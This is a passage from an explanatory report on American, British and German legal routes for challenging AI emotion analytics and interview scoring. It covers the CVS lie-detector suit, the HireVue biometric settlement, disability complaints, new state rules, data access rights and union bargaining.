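Baker and CVS reached a tentative settlement in July 2024 without disclosing any payment or change in CVS's practices, according to HR Dive (2024). The employment lawyer Guy Brenner and two colleagues describe it as an individual settlement, so it gave nothing to the other applicants Baker had wanted to represent, who he said numbered in the thousands.

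The case did encourage more lawsuits. Within two months, Baker's law firm had filed two more proposed class actions against retailers over the missing notice, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* also describes an increase in such cases. An employer can avoid the notice claims by adding two sentences to its application form. Applicants would then learn from the form that lie detector tests are illegal, but not that software will score their interviews.

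Analysts consider the Massachusetts law broader than the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed over alleged lie*. The federal Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices that employers use to form an opinion of a person's honesty. Software that judges honesty from a voice might count as a similar device, but software that scores a transcript would be harder to fit into that definition.

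Neither law helps a call-centre agent whose employer scores her for empathy, because an empathy score doesn't measure honesty. A product like the deception detector that Suen and colleagues tested would be easier to challenge under these laws.

### Collecting a face without written consent

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting biometric data, including face geometry and voiceprints. The company must also publish a policy on how long it keeps the data. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. As with the lie detector law, the claim doesn't depend on whether the resulting score is accurate.

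Kristen Deyerler applied for a job with Varsity Tutors in about September 2019 and was interviewed through HireVue. She sued HireVue on 27 January 2022, alleging that it had, without her written consent, extracted the geometry of her face to produce a score (*Deyerler v. HireVue Inc*, 2022). Five more applicants joined the case, which moved to a federal court.

HireVue replied that nine of the ten interviews in question had collected no visual data, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). A former HireVue executive later said that only one of the six applicants, Max Ellithorpe, had been interviewed with the company's assessment software. If that is right, the other five had used only the video platform and sued over scores that did not exist. The two kinds of interview could look the same to an applicant.

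Judge Jeremy Daniel allowed most of the case to continue on 26 February 2024. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), dealt with several objections that other suppliers could raise:

| HireVue's objection | The judge's response |
|---|---|
| A company based in Utah shouldn't have to answer in an Illinois court | It knowingly sold its software to an Illinois company, which was enough |
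| The facial scans were not "biometric identifiers" | The Act names face geometry, which the applicants said HireVue had collected |
| A newer Illinois law on AI video interviews replaced the biometric law | Employers and suppliers can be subject to both |
| The Act exempts financial institutions, and HireVue worked for a health insurer | Too early to decide, since it depended on facts not yet before the court |
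| It had not profited from the applicants' biometric data | Accepted: selling software is different from selling the data |

The third objection could have hurt applicants the most. The video interview law sets no damages, so if it had replaced the biometric law, applicants would have lost their right to claim $1,000 or more.

Daniel had to take the applicants' allegations as true, as Saris had in Baker's case. He could consider the executive's statement when deciding whether an Illinois court could hear the case, but not when deciding whether the applicants had a valid claim. His ruling therefore didn't establish that HireVue had scanned anybody's face.

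The class action that three applicants dropped in January 2026 was almost certainly Deyerler's case against HireVue. Bloomberg Law gives the same court, judge, defendant and law for the dropped case, and Law360's *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022) confirms that Daniel was the judge in Deyerler's.

The plaintiffs may have dropped the federal case because they were about to settle. On 25 June 2026, a state court in Lake County, Illinois, gave preliminary approval to a $3.75 million settlement with HireVue, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers interviews from 27 January 2017, exactly five years before Deyerler sued, and Illinois allows five years for such claims. Three people represent the class, the same number as dropped the federal case. The matching dates are hard to explain unless the settlement grew out of Deyerler's lawsuit.

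Applicants who filed a valid claim by 13 October could expect about $150 each, or 15 per cent of what the Act provides for a single negligent violation. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund ($1.25 million) plus expenses, and the three representatives for up to $6,000 each. That would leave just under $2.5 million before other costs, enough to pay $150 to about 16,500 people.

Claimants needed either a login from an email notice or a copy of their original HireVue invitation or confirmation. Somebody interviewed in 2017 who didn't receive the notice would have had to find a nine-year-old email. For some who received it, the notice may have been the first sign that software had analysed their face or voice.

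HireVue denies breaking the law, and the settlement contains no admission that it did. The final hearing was scheduled for 28 October 2026, but no result appears to have become public by early December.

The settlement did reveal that HireVue, by its own account, began phasing out the models at issue in 2020 and had retired them all by February 2023, two years after it announced the end of facial analysis. These models seem to include some that scored only voices, which HireVue kept building until 2021, so it may have retired the last face-scoring model before February 2023.

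Other companies have settled under the same law. In July 2025, a federal judge approved a $4.25 million settlement with Lytx, which makes cameras that monitor truck drivers, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). The drivers had alleged that Lytx scanned their faces without proper notice or consent. Such payments give suppliers a good reason to ask for consent or avoid biometric data, but they don't stop an employer from scoring people who sign a consent form.

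### A deaf employee's complaint

The American Civil Liberties Union's 2025 complaint about Intuit and HireVue, which both companies dispute, concerns speech and disability more than emotion. A deaf and Indigenous Intuit employee had to take a HireVue interview when she applied for a promotion, which she didn't get. According to Brenner and colleagues, the complaint alleges that parts of the platform's audio had no subtitles and that she asked for captions produced by a person but was refused.

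The complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Neither agency appears to have announced a result by early December 2026. Such investigations are usually confidential, so it is unclear whether the complaint is still open.

Her disability claim has a practical advantage over most challenges to a score because she can make it without knowing how HireVue's model works. American employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. She knows what she asked for and what answer she got, so she can argue that Intuit should have provided captions.

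Her other claim, that the platform disadvantages people of some races, is much harder to prove because it requires results for whole groups, and an applicant sees only her own. In 2025 the federal commission decided to stop pursuing complaints that rest only on differences between groups' results, though people can still take them to court.

The feedback advising her to "practice active listening" may prove useful as evidence. A cautious employer might decide it is safer to send no feedback, which would leave applicants knowing even less.

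### What newer American rules add

Illinois has regulated AI video interviews since 2020. Before the interview, an employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the recording, explain in general terms how it works and what it assesses, and get their consent. If an applicant later asks for the video to be deleted, the employer must do so within 30 days.

Epstein Becker Green's *Companies Using Video Interviews Beware* (2021) calls the deletion rule vague and warns that it may conflict with employers' duties to keep records. An applicant who suspects discrimination and asks for deletion may also destroy the best evidence of it. The law doesn't require employers to offer another kind of interview to people who refuse, so refusing may end their chance at the job.

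A newer Illinois rule, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. Unlike the biometric law, this rule also covers software that scores only words.

California brought in similar rules on discrimination in October 2025. They mention software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voices in online interviews, and warn that judging people by tone of voice or expression may discriminate against disabled people, among others. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, which should help someone who learns about a score long after a rejection.

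From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require larger businesses that use software to make important employment decisions to tell people beforehand and, if asked, explain how they reached a result about them. But the rules apply only where software replaces human decision-making, or nearly does. So an employer would not owe applicants that explanation if its recruiters properly review each score and have the authority to overrule it.

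These rules mainly address discrimination and secrecy. An employer could comply with all of them and still score every call-centre agent on warmth, as long as it told the agents and the scores didn't disadvantage a protected group.

### Britain: asking for the data

Britain has no ban on emotion analytics at work. The government has left AI largely to existing regulators, so a complaint about one system could go to several bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) handles personal data, employment tribunals hear discrimination claims, and an industry regulator may be interested in how a company treats its customers. For Co-op Legal Services, that would be the solicitors' regulator.

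Data protection law gives British workers a general right to see the data an organisation holds about them, which most Americans lack. A call-centre agent can ask for her recordings and scores, and the employer normally has a month to reply. She can also object to the processing or complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. An emotion score derived from a transcript is personal data, so she has these rights even if the software never analyses her voice.

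A job applicant has to send such a request to the employer. HireVue explains in its 2025 statement that under EU and British law, employers are the "controllers" of applicants' data, who decide why and how to use it, while HireVue is a "processor" acting for them. This makes legal sense because the employer chose to score its applicants. But the human resources employee who handles the request may know very little about how the model works and will probably have to ask HireVue.

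The law gives stronger protection against important decisions made by software alone. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may make more of these decisions than before, but they must tell people, let them respond and provide a human review if they ask for one. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A call-centre agent may have to argue that her manager only approved the software's score, which is difficult if she didn't see how the decision was made.

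In 2022 the ICO warned organisations against relying on emotion analytics, which it considered immature and possibly discriminatory. Its best-known workplace order, however, was about identification. In February 2024 it told Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when it could have used identity cards, and staff had no clear way to refuse.

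The same reasoning could apply to a call centre that scores agents' voices. The employer would have to explain why it couldn't improve service in a less intrusive way, such as by listening to a sample of calls. The order also shows the advantage of involving a regulator, since no Serco employee had to prove a financial loss and the decision covered everybody.

### Challenging scores together

An agent who gets her own scores still can't tell whether the software is biased. In the earlier example of a 3-point accent penalty, she would see that she averages 77, but not that she would average 80 without the penalty. Her employer could refuse to share her colleagues' scores because those are the colleagues' personal data.

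A union could get around this by asking members to request their own scores and share them. Suppose the standard deviation of agents' true average scores is 4 points. If *n* agents with the accent and *n* without it share their scores, the difference between the two groups' averages has a typical chance error of 4 × √(2/*n*) points.

| Agents in each group | Typical chance error | Size of a 3-point gap |
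|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | 0.5 times the error |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.2 times the error |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 2.4 times the error |

A 3-point gap could easily be due to chance with one or five agents in each group, but probably isn't with 20, provided the groups handle similar calls. The union would then have good grounds to demand that people re-score some of the calls.

Unions can also negotiate limits before an employer switches a system on. Few published agreements, if any, deal specifically with emotion scores, and the nearest examples concern cameras and monitoring in general. The Teamsters union's 2023 contract with UPS, for example, restricts cameras that face drivers. A contract can prevent the recording altogether, whereas Lytx's drivers received a payment after they had been scanned.

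German workers have a stronger legal position. An employer there needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The requirement also covers sentiment scores from transcripts. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. The British union representatives whom Pannini and Benassi interviewed often had no such chance to object in time.

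Any limits a union wins should also cover software updates. Otherwise an employer could agree to software that scores greetings, and a year later the supplier could add a score for empathy, perhaps without the union noticing.

### Why nobody has tested a score in court

To challenge the accuracy of a score, a claimant would need the recording, the model that scored it and an expert to examine both. The employer has the recording and the supplier has the model. In an American lawsuit, the claimant can usually demand both once a judge lets the case continue. Baker and CVS settled five months after Saris's ruling. The applicants, almost certainly Deyerler's group, dropped their federal case two months after Daniel refused to dismiss it again.

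Settling at that point suits both sides. The company avoids the cost of a trial and the risk that an expert will examine its model in public. The applicants avoid the risk of losing, and few would pay an expert thousands of dollars to pursue a claim worth $500 or $1,000. But the next applicant has to start from the beginning, because a settlement doesn't establish how the software works.

Laws that shift the burden of proof can help, as Robin Pocornie's case against her Dutch university showed. American applicants usually have to get much further into a case before the other side must produce its data.

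It would also help if people could more easily sue suppliers over discrimination. Job applicants are testing this in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applications. They allege that its tools disadvantaged older people, disabled people and some racial groups. A judge has denied most of Workday's latest request to dismiss parts of the case, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The case isn't about emotion, but a final ruling against Workday would make it harder for suppliers of emotion analytics to send every complaint to the employer.

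Regulators can examine accuracy more easily than applicants can, because they can demand evidence without first proving that a particular person lost a job. The Budapest Bank case is an example. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission does not appear to have announced any action on EPIC's complaint about HireVue.
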